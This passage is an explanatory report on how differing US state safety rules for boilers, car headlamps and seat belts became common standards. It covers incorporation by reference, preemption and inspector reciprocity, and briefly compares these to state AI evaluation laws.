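# How differing state safety rules become common technical standards, and whether state AI testing rules could do the same

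## What state safety rules consist of and how they can differ

In the United States, product safety rules can come from the federal government, the states, or both. Each state legislature may decide for itself how hot a heater can get or how thick a boiler wall must be, and for long periods neighbouring states set different rules. In several industries the rules later became nearly the same everywhere. States adopted a shared boiler code, car-equipment rules moved from state law into a federal vehicle safety law of 1966, and one laboratory test for cigarettes spread from state to state. Convergence means that differing state rules come to require the same thing, even if their wording differs. State legislatures have now started to write safety laws for artificial intelligence (AI), so AI companies, like the makers of these earlier products, face several governments regulating one product.

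State safety rules can differ in small ways, such as which form a company must fill in, or in large ways, such as whether a product is banned. The differences are easier to see with a hypothetical product, a portable electric heater that one company sells in States A, B and C.

### The parts of a rule

Suppose the legislature of State A worries about heaters setting curtains on fire and passes a rule with five parts. The scope defines which products the rule covers, here portable electric heaters for household use. The test method is a written procedure for measuring the product. A laboratory puts the heater in a room at 20 °C, runs it at full power for an hour and records the temperature of the hottest point on the front grille. The performance threshold, which is separate from the test method, defines which results pass. In State A, the grille may not exceed 90 °C. Conformity assessment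 is how someone checks that the heater meets the rule, and the maker, an outside auditor or an official may do it. State A lets the maker test its own heaters and sign a declaration. The fifth part is paperwork, and State A requires a copy of the test results to be sent to the fire marshal within 30 days of the first sale.

If all three states begin with that rule, State B can change any one part and leave the other four alone.

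| Part | States A and C | State B | What the maker faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Household heaters | Household and office heaters | An office model needs testing for State B only |
| Test method | Bare grille | Towel draped over the grille | A second round of tests, with readings that do not compare |
| Performance threshold | 90 °C | 80 °C | A heater that reaches 85 °C is unlawful in State B |
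| Conformity assessment | Maker's own test | Outside laboratory only | The same heater and the same reading, plus a laboratory's bill |
| Paperwork | Report within 30 days of first sale | Report before first sale, on State B's form | A later launch in State B |

A safety rule's test method and its threshold are separate, though people often confuse them. Pennsylvania's law on benefits for injured workers has the same structure, although it concerns people rather than products. A doctor examines the worker and calculates a percentage of impairment using the American Medical Association's *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*. According to the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania in *Connelly v. Keystone Home Health Service* (2026), the legislature at first presumed total disability at a rating of 50% or more. In 2018 it lowered the threshold to 35% and kept the manual, but specified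 a particular edition. A worker with a 40% rating would be presumed totally disabled under the new law but not under the old one, even though the injury is the same.

Conformity assessment alone can keep a product out of a state. In the 1980s a Missouri company bought new safety valves for boilers, adjusted some of them to its customers' specifications and resold them. Kansas inspectors rejected the adjusted valves because they lacked the "VR" stamp that state rules required. Only a private body, the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, could authorise a company to use the stamp, according to the US District Court for the District of Kansas in *North Amer. Safety Valve Industries v. Wolgast* (1987).

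The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors also drafts a complete boiler law for legislatures to adopt. Lawyers call such a text a model code, and it has no legal force until a legislature adopts it. The Board's *Recommended Boiler and Pressure Vessel Safety Legislation* (2005) treats exemptions, technical standards, inspections, certificates and reports separately, and in the introduction the Board invites each state to modify the text to suit local conditions. A state can therefore adopt the same engineering standards as its neighbour but exempt different boilers.

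### Three kinds of difference

How much a difference matters depends less on which part it sits in than on whether one heater can satisfy everybody.

One product can often comply with two states' rules, as when one rule is a stricter version of the other. If State A allows a heater's grille to reach 90 °C and State B allows 80 °C, a heater that stays under 80 °C is lawful in both. The maker only has to decide whether cooler grilles everywhere cost less than two production lines. Comparing the limits this way depends on a common test method. A limit of 90 °C on a bare grille may be stricter or looser than a limit of 100 °C on a grille covered by a towel, and the only way to find out is to run both tests on the same heaters.

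Sometimes no single heater can meet two states' rules. For example, State B might require a heater that overheats to stay off until a person resets it by hand, because an unattended heater is a fire risk. State C might require the heater to restart by itself once it cools, so that pipes don't freeze. Both rules are reasonable, but the maker has to build two models and distribute them separately, or stop selling in one state. Making either rule stricter or looser doesn't help, so the conflict lasts until one legislature changes what it requires.

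The remaining differences don't affect the heater itself. All three states require the same test and the same result, but one requires the report within 30 days, another requires it before the first sale, and the third has its own form with its own definition of "model". Complying takes staff time, which is a greater burden for a small company than for a large one, and a missed deadline can bring a penalty even when the heater is safe. These differences are probably the easiest to remove, since no legislature has to change its view of what is safe. One tool for this is reciprocity, in which one state accepts a check carried out under another state's authority. The National Board's model law applies a version of this to inspectors, who can qualify in a new state by holding a certificate from a state whose examination is of equal standard.

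### Why states may regulate, and how they borrow rules

States do not need permission from Congress to regulate heaters. They hold what the Supreme Court calls the police power. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023), a guide for members of Congress, explains that this is the general power of governing, including regulation for public health, safety and welfare. The federal government lacks this general power, so Congress must base its laws on specific powers granted in the Constitution. For products, that is usually its power over commerce among the states.

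Few legislatures have the engineers to write a test method from scratch, so they borrow existing ones. A state can copy an outside document into its statute word for word, but more often it uses incorporation by reference, which makes the document binding by naming it. The document may come from a trade association, a federal agency or another state. The Minnesota Court of Appeals (2023) held that the state's pollution agency had not improperly handed its rulemaking power to California when it incorporated California's vehicle emission standards by reference.

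Private bodies revise their documents, however, so a state has to decide whether its law will change with them. It can adopt a fixed edition, such as "the 2020 heater standard", which stays the law until the state acts again. Or it can adopt "the heater standard, as amended", so that each new edition becomes law on the day the committee publishes it. Automatic updating would keep every state on the same text without further action, but many state courts have refused to allow it.

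In an early ruling, *State v. Crawford* (1919), the Supreme Court of Kansas refused to enforce a state law requiring that "all electric wiring shall be in accordance with the national electrical code". Insurers, electricians and other trades had drawn up that code in 1897, and it changed every two years, but the law did not name an edition. Prosecutors had charged theatre operators whose wiring was not inside conduit or armoured cable. The court threw out the charges because only the legislature could make law, and it could not pass that job to a private group, however expert. The court noted that an owner might rewire a building to meet the code, only for the committee to meet in another city and revise it. Ordinary owners had no official way to find out what the code contained, and they could not petition the people who wrote it, a conference that met "here, there or anywhere in North America".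 The court said that if the legislature wanted a rule from the code, it should copy the rule out and pass it like any other law.

Later courts kept the objection but let a legislature adopt a document by naming it, without copying it. Washington's supreme court, in *State Ex Rel. Kirschner v. Urquhart* (1957), observed that the Kansas law would have raised no question had it named the 1915 code or any other edition then in existence. The South Dakota Supreme Court (1970) stated a similar general rule for government texts, under which a state may adopt existing federal law or another state's existing law, but adopting their future laws is generally an unconstitutional delegation of legislative power. Rossi, in *Dynamic Incorporation of Federal Law*, likewise found that many state courts bar their legislatures from adopting future federal law. This is a problem for any state that wants to commit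 to accepting a future federal rule.

Pennsylvania has tried both approaches in its workers' compensation law. The law first told doctors to use the "most recent edition" of the American Medical Association's manual. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania struck down this requirement in *Protz, M., Aplt. v. WCAB (Derry Area SD)* (2017). The legislature then named one printing of the sixth edition, and an injured worker challenged that too, arguing that a fixed text would go out of date. The Commonwealth Court rejected the challenge in August 2026 because a legislature that adopts an existing text as its own standard is making law itself rather than giving that power away. The worker did have a point about the text ageing, since a revised edition took effect on 1 July 2021. The Pennsylvania Medical Society, in *AMA Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment 6th edition* (2021), had to tell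 its doctors to keep using the April 2009 printing.

A state can take a middle course by reviewing each new edition before it becomes binding. Concurring in *Protz*, Chief Justice Saylor limited the objection to cases that lack "some sort of ongoing legislative or administrative review". Kansas had already built such a review into its boiler law, which is why the valve company lost its lawsuit in 1987. The company argued that the National Board could rewrite Kansas law at will, but the federal court disagreed. The state's regulations named the 1983 editions, and a later edition would bind nobody until the responsible agency had put it through official approval, a public hearing and examination by the legislature. An agency can do this without a new statute, but it has to repeat the process for each edition.

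States update the standards they adopt at different speeds, and some hardly at all. The Kansas Legislature's *Adoption of standards* (2023), the section of state law that covers heating systems in mobile homes, cites a document from 1975. States keep the electrical code more current, but still unevenly. By October 2025, 20 states had finished moving to the 2023 edition, the trade magazine EC&M reported in *Unpacking Key Revisions to the 2026 NEC*, citing the code's publisher. Ten more were in the process of moving to it, seven from the 2020 edition, two from 2017 and one from 2008. An electrician who works across these states may therefore meet four editions of the same code.

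### Federal limits on state rules

Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. In express preemption, Congress writes the displacement into a statute, and its reach depends heavily on the exact wording. Under the federal vehicle safety law, once a federal standard covers some aspect of a car's performance, a state's own standard for that aspect must be identical. Other statutes bar state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. As Adkins and colleagues note, the Supreme Court has applied that phrase even where a company could obey both governments at once, so it bars stricter state rules as well as contradictory ones. The pesticide statute has a clause of this type for labels. In June 2026 the Court held, by seven votes to two, that the clause bars state-law suits over a missing cancer warning when the federal agency had approved the label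 without one, as Hjelmaas reports in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. The same statute lets states restrict the sale or use of the pesticide itself. Preemption can thus remove one part of a state's rule and leave the rest. For the heater, Congress could bar state rules on the warning label but still let states limit the grille temperature.

Courts can also infer preemption when a federal statute has no clause about it, which is called implied preemption. Federal regulation may be so thorough that it leaves the states no room to regulate, as with nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. Or a state rule may conflict with a federal one, either because nobody can obey both or because the state rule is an obstacle to what Congress wanted. Obstacle cases are the hardest to predict because judges must work out what Congress intended. If Congress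 meant a federal limit of 90 °C as a minimum safety standard, State B can keep its stricter limit of 80 °C, but not if Congress meant to stop states from setting stricter limits. Justice Thomas has rejected obstacle preemption entirely as inconsistent with the Constitution. The Supreme Court sometimes starts from a presumption that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police power, and at other times decides preemption cases without mentioning it. Where Congress and federal agencies have made no law on a subject, a preemption claim is usually weak.

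The Constitution also limits state laws when Congress has done nothing. It gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts read this as an implied ban on state laws that unduly restrict that commerce, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. State A may not favour its own heater factories over those of State B, except in rare cases. A law that treats all makers alike usually survives, unless its burden on commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. In the leading recent case, in 2023, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, wherever the farm was. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) describes a badly divided court. All the justices refused to strike down a state law merely because it affects business elsewhere.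 Four of them reasoned that farmers could change their methods, keep a separate supply for California or leave that market, and a heater maker has the same choices. Justice Kavanaugh replied that California's share of the market left farmers little real choice. No opinion settled what courts should do when two states impose conflicting requirements, so if one state requires a manual reset and another an automatic restart, the heater maker cannot be sure that this doctrine will help.

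### AI models, evaluations and frontier developers

The AI models that recent state laws address are computer programs that developers train instead of writing line by line. To train a model, the developer runs it on large amounts of text and other data and adjusts its internal numbers, often many billions of them, to improve its output. Legislatures have used the number of arithmetic operations in training to set the scope of their laws, usually with a threshold of 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros). A company that trains a model above the threshold in a state's law is a frontier developer. The operation count is only a proxy for danger, as wattage would be if State A used it to decide which heaters to cover. Wattage is easy to check but only weakly related to how hot the grille gets.

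An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might ask a model several hundred questions about handling dangerous viruses and compare its answers with those of specialists. Another might put the model in a simulated computer network and see whether it can break into a protected machine. The result depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that the evaluator uses to bring out the model's full ability. A model that fails a hacking task after one plain request may succeed when given fifty attempts and a tool for running code. If an evaluation doesn't specify the elicitation, two honest laboratories can report different results for the same model, just as they could for the same heater if a test didn't specify how long to run it.

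Many frontier developers also publish a safety framework, a document on how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. The company often chooses its own evaluations and the results that would make it hold a model back. This is like the heater's maker choosing its own test method and threshold. A state may then require the company to publish these choices, follow them, or let somebody else check.

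A heater company that faces two incompatible rules can fit a different switch for each state, but an AI developer generally offers one model over the internet to customers everywhere. The developer can block a feature or add a notice in one state. If two states made conflicting demands about training, however, it would have to train a second model or withdraw from one of the states.

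## How separate state boiler rules became one code

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel that turns water to steam under pressure, and it can explode if a seam fails. Factories, farms, steamboats and railways in nineteenth-century America ran on boilers, and explosions were common. There were 159 in 1880, the year the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was founded, and more than 2,000 in the society's first decade, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. Owners kept raising the pressure, from about 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890. *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history of California's boiler rules by Cook, a state engineer, puts the deaths in the early 1900s at 400 to 500 a year.

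Congress had already regulated steamboat boilers. From 1852 it required makers of boiler iron to stamp their names on each plate. In 1872 it required them to stamp the plate's strength as well and added a penalty for false stamps, and from 1877 federal inspectors tested the plates themselves. According to *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service* (1903), by the boiler maker Edward D. Meier, one person died for every 138,700 steamboat passengers around 1860, and one for every 2.3 million in the decade to 1888. Meier credited the whole decline to inspection, which probably overstates its effect.

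Laws for boilers on land were harder to pass. The American Boiler Manufacturers' Association, in which Meier was active, asked state legislatures for inspection laws in 1890, 1891, 1892, 1895 and 1896 and failed each time. Legislators did not want to burden the farmers and oil drillers who bought portable boilers. Most explosions happened in the countryside, where those buyers lived. Meier counted 1,985 rural explosions from 1886 to 1896, compared with 157 in cities and towns.

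### Brockton, Canton and the first state rules

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, which employed more than 400 people. It tore through the four-storey building, and the roof and floors fell in on the workers (City of Brockton, *The Grover Disaster*, 2018). Burning coals and broken gas lines then set the wreckage on fire. The disaster killed 58 people and injured 117. After another shoe-factory explosion, at Lynn in 1906, the governor demanded action in an inaugural address. Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. The rules limited pressure (to 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers) and covered details as small as rivets.

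Ohio passed its boiler law after a disaster of its own. On 17 May 1910 three boilers exploded together at a tin-plate mill in Canton, killing at least fifteen people. They had been in place for less than a year. Ohio's steam engineers had wanted an inspection law for some time, but two bills had failed in the previous legislative session. The magazine Farm Collector, in its history of the Ohio law, also repeats a complaint that the state had become a dumping ground for old boilers. When Indiana or another state with an inspection law banned a boiler, a dealer could repaint it, coat it with tar and sell it in Ohio. If the complaint was accurate, each state that tightened its rules made the problem worse for neighbours that had none.

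The Ohio legislature passed its act in May 1911 and created a Board of Boiler Rules with power to write the details. Boilers built elsewhere had to pass inspection under Ohio's rules when they arrived. Michigan and then other states also wrote codes, as did some cities, including Detroit in 1910.

Each state wrote its rules in response to deaths, without coordinating with the others. A maker who sold in several states had to design for each one and have an inspector from each approve the boiler and punch the state's stamp into the metal. According to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, C. E. Gorton, who chaired a lobby for uniform boiler laws, recalled seeing a boiler with twenty-two stamps and joked that two more would have needed an extension to the boiler. Gorton's lobbying gave him reason to pick an extreme example, so twenty-two was surely not typical.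 Cook reports that a boiler could not be used in a state until it met that state's requirements, which makers found difficult and expensive.

### What the engineers had to build on

Private groups had been writing boiler standards for decades. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, insured boilers and sent its own inspectors to look inside them. It had to pay for explosions, so it had a strong reason to find cracks early. By 1920 its inspectors had made 3.8 million internal inspections and condemned about 30,000 boilers, according to company figures reproduced by Cook. In 1888 the company developed standards for building boilers.

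According to Brennan's history, the boiler makers adopted Hartford's standards in 1889 as their Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications. Meier, who took part, recalled that the new association adopted standards only for materials that year. He proposed a committee on uniform specifications in 1897, and the members adopted its report unanimously on 4 October 1898. By Meier's dates, which are the better evidence, makers who all wanted uniformity still needed nine years to agree on a text among themselves.

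ASME's 1884 *Code for the Conduct of Trials of Steam Boilers* set out a test method but no safety threshold, so an engineer could follow it exactly even if the boiler was unsafe.

A failed federal bill had also shown how a code could go wrong. In 1892 Senator Frye introduced new rules for steamboat boilers. Engineers had drafted the technical part in private, without consulting plate makers, boiler builders or shipowners. The builders found that it ignored long-established practice on the western rivers and lakes. Some of its rules would have kept a large part of the country's inland and coastal shipping in port until Congress repealed them. The manufacturers' association, Atlantic shipping interests and federal inspectors together urged the bill's defeat, although all said they wanted reform.

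### The committee of 1911 and its critics

Meier became president of ASME and in 1911 proposed that the society write a boiler code. ASME appointed a committee on 15 September 1911. Its chairman, John A. Stevens, was a consulting engineer who had served on the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules, according to ASME. The other members were an insurance engineer, two professors, a steel producer and two boiler manufacturers, with Meier himself. Meier and one of the manufacturers died before the work was finished.

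The committee also recruited an advisory group of seventeen engineers and listed them by the interest each represented. Four represented the railways, two boiler users, one boiler insurance and one the makers of threshing machines. The rest came mostly from the makers of different kinds of boiler, including Gorton for steel heating boilers. All seventeen approved the rules, according to the committee's covering letter, which the California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916) reprinted with the code. The inclusion of the threshing-machine makers is interesting because their customers were the farmers for whose sake legislatures had rejected inspection in the 1890s.

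Some engineers and company officials still opposed the code because they found it too complicated or disliked regulation as such. Some manufacturers objected to limits on steam pressure, and several railway managers wanted separate inspection requirements for locomotives. The angriest critic, John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, wrote to ASME in 1914 to protest against "propaganda for state control of boiler design". He accused the society of underhanded dealing and of trying to sabotage competitors' companies. Parker's letter appears in ASME's own history without any examination of the charge. His worry had some basis, since boiler manufacturers sat on the committee and a code that becomes law can shut out a rival's design.

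The committee answered some of these objections in the code itself. It limited the code to stationary boilers, which left out the railways, and locomotives got their own part only in 1921. It also kept the rules close to what makers were already doing. According to the covering letter, the rules should not cause "undue hardship by departing too widely from present practice". This is probably a large part of why the code spread. Most reputable makers could comply without rebuilding their shops, and the firms that had to change were those building weaker boilers.

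ASME published the code in the spring of 1915 as the 1914 edition, which had 114 small pages. Nearly all of it concerned new boilers, and only five pages dealt with boilers already in service. The committee asked for a permanent committee to succeed it, revise the rules and hold a meeting at least every two years where any interested party could speak. In June 1915 ASME set a procedure for answering questions about what the rules meant. Until then no sitting state official had been on the committee. In October 1916 the society added a conference committee made up solely of representatives of the states and cities adopting the code, according to ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology*.

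### From a private book to state law

ASME's code was only a model, so it was not binding until a government adopted it. The American Uniform Boiler Law Society, which Gorton later chaired, campaigned for states to adopt it. The society's influence on any one legislature is hard to separate from that of the local engineers, insurers and inspectors who wanted the same result.

The campaign had a commercial argument as well as a safety one, and both appear in the title of a law passed by the Maryland General Assembly (1920). The law was meant to protect life and property, to allow "the free interchange of boilers between States", and to make manufacturers and steel mills more efficient through standardisation. The legislature left the technical content to a Board of Boiler Rules, made up of three state officials who were to write rules uniform with those of other states. The rules applied only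 to boilers installed in future, so Maryland owners did not have to scrap their existing ones.

California is the most detailed example of this process. In 1915 and 1916 its Industrial Accident Commission, which had the power to set safety standards, asked two committees, in San Francisco and Los Angeles, to draft boiler rules. Boiler makers, an oil company, an electric utility, insurers, city officials and several unions had seats. The committees proposed adding the 1914 edition of ASME's code to California's rules, with changes to ten paragraphs, all about existing boilers. California adopted ASME's text for new boilers unchanged.

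California printed the whole code in its own rule book, so an owner could read the law in one place, unlike the owners in the Kansas wiring case. By 1925 California had stopped reprinting the code and was instead selling copies of a special edition for $1.30 plus postage.

The draft allowed boilers built to other rules but made them unattractive. A new boiler without ASME's stamp needed a joint inspection by the Commission and another certified inspector, and a factor of safety of at least six. The factor of safety is the pressure that would burst the boiler divided by the pressure at which the owner may run it. In California, a boiler that would burst at 600 pounds per square inch could therefore run at no more than 100 without the stamp, compared with 120 under ASME's factor of five.

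The only objection Cook records came from western boiler makers, who feared that eastern companies would take over their market once every state accepted the same product. The Commission went ahead, and the rules took effect on 1 January 1917. Cook reports that California's leading manufacturer then built more boilers in three years than in the previous ten, and 30% more cheaply. This is a state official's account of a single company, and the three years included American participation in the First World War, when demand for industrial equipment was high. It does show that the leading firm didn't collapse as feared, but the sources don't cover the smaller ones.

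By 1921 Ohio, Pennsylvania, California, New Jersey, Missouri, New York and Wisconsin all applied the ASME code to new boilers, according to a table Cook reproduces. The worst of the old boilers had lap seams, in which the edges of the plate overlap and the rivets go through both layers. Cracks form inside the overlap, where an inspector can't see them, and states disagreed about how far to trust such a boiler as it aged.

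| State | Rules for new boilers in 1921 | Factor of safety, new boiler | Factor of safety, lap-seam boiler over 20 years old | Highest pressure for that old boiler if it would burst at 600 pounds per square inch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | ASME code | 5 | 4.5 | 133 |
| New York | ASME code | 5 | 5.5 | 109 |
| California | ASME code | 5 | 5.5 | 109 |
| Massachusetts | Its own rules | 5 | 6 | 100 |

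These differences did little harm to trade because old boilers mostly stayed where they were. The code's drafters and the states had focused on new boilers, which crossed state lines. Massachusetts, the first state with rules, was now the exception, although its safety factor for new boilers was the same as everyone else's. It had less to gain from switching because it had built a working system early.

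Later legislatures often used a looser formula than California's. The Maine Legislature's *An Act Relating to the Use of Steam Boilers* (1935) required a state board to write rules that "conform as nearly as practicable" to the ASME code and the society's later amendments. The board had five members: the state labour commissioner and representatives of boiler users, makers, operating engineers and insurers. ASME's revisions took effect in Maine only once the board adopted them as rules, and rules that raised construction standards did not bind anyone for another six months. Requiring the board to adopt each change, like the review in Kansas's boiler law, avoids much of the constitutional objection to automatic updating. The formula also makes the ASME code the default, so the board needs a reason only when it departs from the code. Maryland's legislature used nearly the same formula in 1969,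 with "possible" in place of "practicable".

### One inspector and one stamp

If every state had adopted ASME's code word for word in 1915, an Ohio boiler maker would have needed only one design, but inspectors certified by different states would still have repeated the same checks. Much of what the code governs, such as the quality of the plate and the inside of the seams, is hidden once the boiler is complete, so an inspector has to see the work before then. California's draft rules required a new boiler to have the stamp of an inspector with a certificate of competency, which only California's Commission could issue, after its own examination. An Ohio inspector without that certificate could not stamp boilers for California, however well he knew the code.

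In June 1919 Carl O. Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, began pressing for an organisation that would give inspectors everywhere the same qualifications. On 2 December Myers and six other chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. According to the National Board's *Our First 100 Years*, they wanted a uniform examination for all states to use. Early members included the inspectors of eight states, one Pennsylvania county and six cities, Philadelphia and St. Louis among them.

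Myers called the new organisation "the states consolidated into one body" and summed up its aims as one code, one inspector and one stamp. It was private, but its members were the officials who enforced boiler law in their own jurisdictions, so when they agreed to trust a certificate, they could often act on that agreement. Its first general meeting, in Detroit in February 1921, coincided with a session of ASME's code committee, and ASME gave it a seat on that committee, so the officials who enforced the rules now had a say in writing them.

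An inspector who passes the National Board's examination receives a commission, the Board's certificate of competence. A manufacturer builds a boiler to the ASME code, and a commissioned inspector checks it in the shop. The manufacturer then files a data report with the National Board and marks the boiler as registered. When the boiler reaches another state, the chief inspector there can rely on the mark and look up the report. The original filing fee ranged from 25 cents for the smallest boilers to $3 for the largest.

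States still had to choose to accept the commission through their own laws. Maine required an inspection during construction by either a Maine-authorised inspector or one with a National Board certificate. From 1925, California required inspectors to score 75% on the National Board's examination. This is reciprocity through a common third party, and it requires only one decision from each state. Direct reciprocity among forty-eight states would require the states in each of 1,128 pairs to decide whether the other's examination was good enough.

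By 1924, five years after the National Board was founded, manufacturers had put its designation on 20,000 boilers. Seventy-five manufacturers could register boilers, and 338 inspectors held commissions. The register has since received 59 million reports, and it has recently taken in 1.8 million items a year. Brennan estimates that it covers 90% of such equipment made in North America.

### Who employs the inspector

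Most states never hired enough inspectors to do this work alone, so they relied on insurers, who already inspected boilers. California's draft exempted a boiler from the state's annual inspection if an insurance company inspected it regularly, used inspectors who held state certificates and applied the state's rules, and sent in each annual report within 21 days. The insurer also had to tell the Commission immediately if it refused or cancelled insurance on a boiler, giving the location and the reason.

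Maine tied state certification more tightly to insurance. An insurer's inspector could certify a boiler for the state and suspend the certificate, which lapsed as soon as the insurance did. The insurer paid the inspector's salary, so the state did not have to fund these inspections. Owners of insured boilers were exempt from the state's inspection fees, which gave them a cheap way to comply.

The arrangement depends on the inspector's employer having money at stake. An insurer that passes a bad boiler may have to pay for the explosion, which gives it a better incentive than a fee from the owner would. But insurers choose their customers, so states still need their own staff to inspect uninsured boilers. The model law of the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors also shields inspection agencies from lawsuits over what an inspection missed, unless their active negligence during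 the inspection caused the harm. It also allows a large company to inspect its own boilers with qualified staff, provided the state approves its inspection department. The 1916 California draft had allowed much the same.

### The code today

South Carolina was the last state to adopt the code, ninety years after the first edition. Its legislators introduced twenty boiler bills over thirty years, and nineteen died in committee. A National Board article from 2005 attributes the failures to commercial users of pressure equipment, who opposed regulation, and to the boiler industry, which wrote letters and testified but never met with those users to ask what they objected to. The users' main objection was to rules for pressure vessels, the tanks that hold gas or liquid under pressure without a fire beneath them. The twentieth bill left pressure vessels out, and the opposition ended. While the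 bill was before the legislature, an explosion in Columbia killed a boiler operator, Tommy Jarvis, and his family lobbied for the bill. The governor, who had promised voters less regulation, let it become law in May 2005 without signing it.

ASME reported in 2024 that 49 of the 50 states had adopted parts of its code by law. The National Board's *Stamping Requirements by Jurisdiction* (2024) gives the same total, with Idaho as the exception, but the requirements vary. Seventeen states require every ASME stamp where it applies, and the others require only particular ones. Wyoming requires stamps only for pressure vessels, which South Carolina exempts by law. Massachusetts now also requires ASME stamps, and its regulations allow its board to adopt the rules of "a recognized engineering organization".

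States also use different editions of the code. Rhode Island adopted the 2025 edition in a regulation it filed that October, while the National Board lists Alabama on the 2017 edition and Alaska on the 2013 one, in entries the two states last reviewed in 2022. Different editions mean that electricians have to work differently in each state. This is less of a problem for boilers because a boiler usually has to meet the edition it was built under, so a new edition doesn't make older boilers unlawful. The Maine Legislature's *An Act Relating to Boilers, Air Tanks and Unfired Pressure Vessels* (1951) defined the code as the edition for the boiler's year of construction. Under South Carolina's act, conforming to the most recent edition is enough, whatever else the state's regulations contain.

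States mostly change the scope of the rules and the paperwork. Alabama exempts boilers on farms, heating boilers in homes and small apartment houses, and pressure vessels used in oil and gas processing. Alaska exempts miniature boilers that hobbyists exhibit, and it puts its own registration number on every boiler. Fees and reporting deadlines also vary. Alaska still accepts insurers' inspections in place of its own, and an insurer's inspector with a commission from another state that has adopted the ASME code can apply for an Alaskan one by sending in a photocopy. Alaskan inspectors can still refuse a boiler, but rarely because of differences in states' design preferences, such as the type of seam.

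Congress never passed a general boiler law. It regulated steamboats and locomotives in interstate commerce, which state boiler laws don't cover. The states reached nearly the same rules for factories, schools and apartment blocks by themselves, in laws that any of them could repeal. According to ASME's chronology, the federal government also decided in 1968 to use the society's voluntary codes in regulating industry.

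## How state car-equipment rules became federal standards

States had copied a model code for boilers, but cars ended up under federal law. Engineers wrote voluntary standards, states put many of them into their laws, and in 1966 Congress ordered a federal official to turn the existing standards into national ones. Most of the engineers worked through the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), a professional association founded in 1905. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, SAE was the main source of vehicle safety rules for decades, and states often relied on it for rules on brakes, headlamps and windscreen wipers.

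### Approved headlamps

Americans had about one million registered motor vehicles in 1912 and more than 17 million in 1924. Electric headlamps made night driving practical, but the bare beam dazzled oncoming drivers. Makers tried frosted bulbs and ground glass, which cut the glare but left the road dark. According to *Motor-Vehicle Headlighting* (Carlson 1925), a circular of the federal Bureau of Standards, the Bureau could test a lamp but had no power to approve one. That power usually belonged to a state's commissioner of motor vehicles, and many states required a laboratory test before approval. Each state used whichever laboratory it found convenient.

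Neighbouring states' vehicle laws differed enough that a motorist driving through several states could break the law by accident. For example, some legislatures specified how far ahead a spotlight's beam had to meet the road, while others required a special lens.

The Illuminating Engineering Society's 1922 specification supplied a common headlamp test. It set out test points in the beam and the candlepower required at each, so it was both a test method and a performance threshold. To apply it, the Bureau mounted a pair of headlamps in a dark hall or tunnel, put a light meter 100 feet away and turned the lamps to measure the light at each point. Many states based their approvals on the specification.

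The commissioners of ten or twelve eastern states then formed an informal group, the Eastern Conference of Motor Vehicle Administrators. They couldn't change their states' statutes, but they could agree on which devices to approve. Their shared list from March 1925 included more than thirty headlamp devices, and a car with any of them, properly adjusted, was legal in most states.

To see how lamps performed on the road, the Bureau's staff also examined some 400 cars of 58 makes. They found a device from the approved list on 72% of the cars, but lights in good condition on only 5.5%. Nearly three quarters had a bulb out of focus, and 39% had dirty reflectors. The staff judged that more than half would dazzle an oncoming driver on a level road. The commissioners had agreed on the hardware, and most of the trouble came from poor adjustment and upkeep.

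### One lamp for every car

The sealed-beam headlamp dealt with several of those faults at the factory. Its lens, reflector and filament form one closed glass unit, so the filament stays in focus and dirt can't reach the reflector. When the lamp fails, the owner replaces the whole unit.

The states had another reason to want a common headlamp standard. Makers had been selling so many kinds of lens, reflector and bulb that local service stations often had no spares, according to *Glare from Headlamps and other Front Mounted Lamps*, by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that now sets car standards. The states agreed to standardise on sealed beams, using SAE's specifications so that the lamps would be interchangeable.

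By then, state officials had a national body, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, founded in 1933. Citroënvie's *The Sealed-beam Headlight and North American Citroëns*, a history on an enthusiasts' site, reports that the association voted in 1939 for a round lamp seven inches across. NHTSA dates the states' agreement to about 1937. The later date fits the cars better, since round sealed beams replaced earlier headlamps from 1940. Classic Cars Today Online attributes the change to a US law of 1940, but the states still regulated car equipment then.

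Owners clearly benefited, since for decades, according to The Autopian, they could buy a headlamp at any parts shop regardless of which car it was for. The same article makes the common complaint that the agreement froze design. From 1957 makers could use four 5.75-inch lamps instead of two seven-inch ones, but they had no other choice of shape until 1975. Classic Cars Today Online reports that even the four-lamp layout was illegal in a few states at first. Once every state required the same lamp, a maker that wanted a different one had to persuade all of them or build two versions of the car. These are enthusiasts' accounts, but NHTSA's records confirm that the rule was rigid after 1968, when the sealed-beam requirement became federal law.

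### Seat belts

Every car already had headlamps, so the states only had to agree on which kind. With seat belts, the states forced makers and dealers to add something most buyers had not asked for. SAE published its first seat-belt standard in 1954, but it only described what counted as a sound belt and did not require anyone to install one.

In 1961, Wisconsin became the first state to require seat belts in the front seats of new cars, starting with the 1962 model year. The state's motor vehicle department had to approve the types of belt, and the law required it to accept any belt and anchorage that met SAE's specifications. Belt makers that followed those specifications therefore did not have to meet a separate Wisconsin standard.

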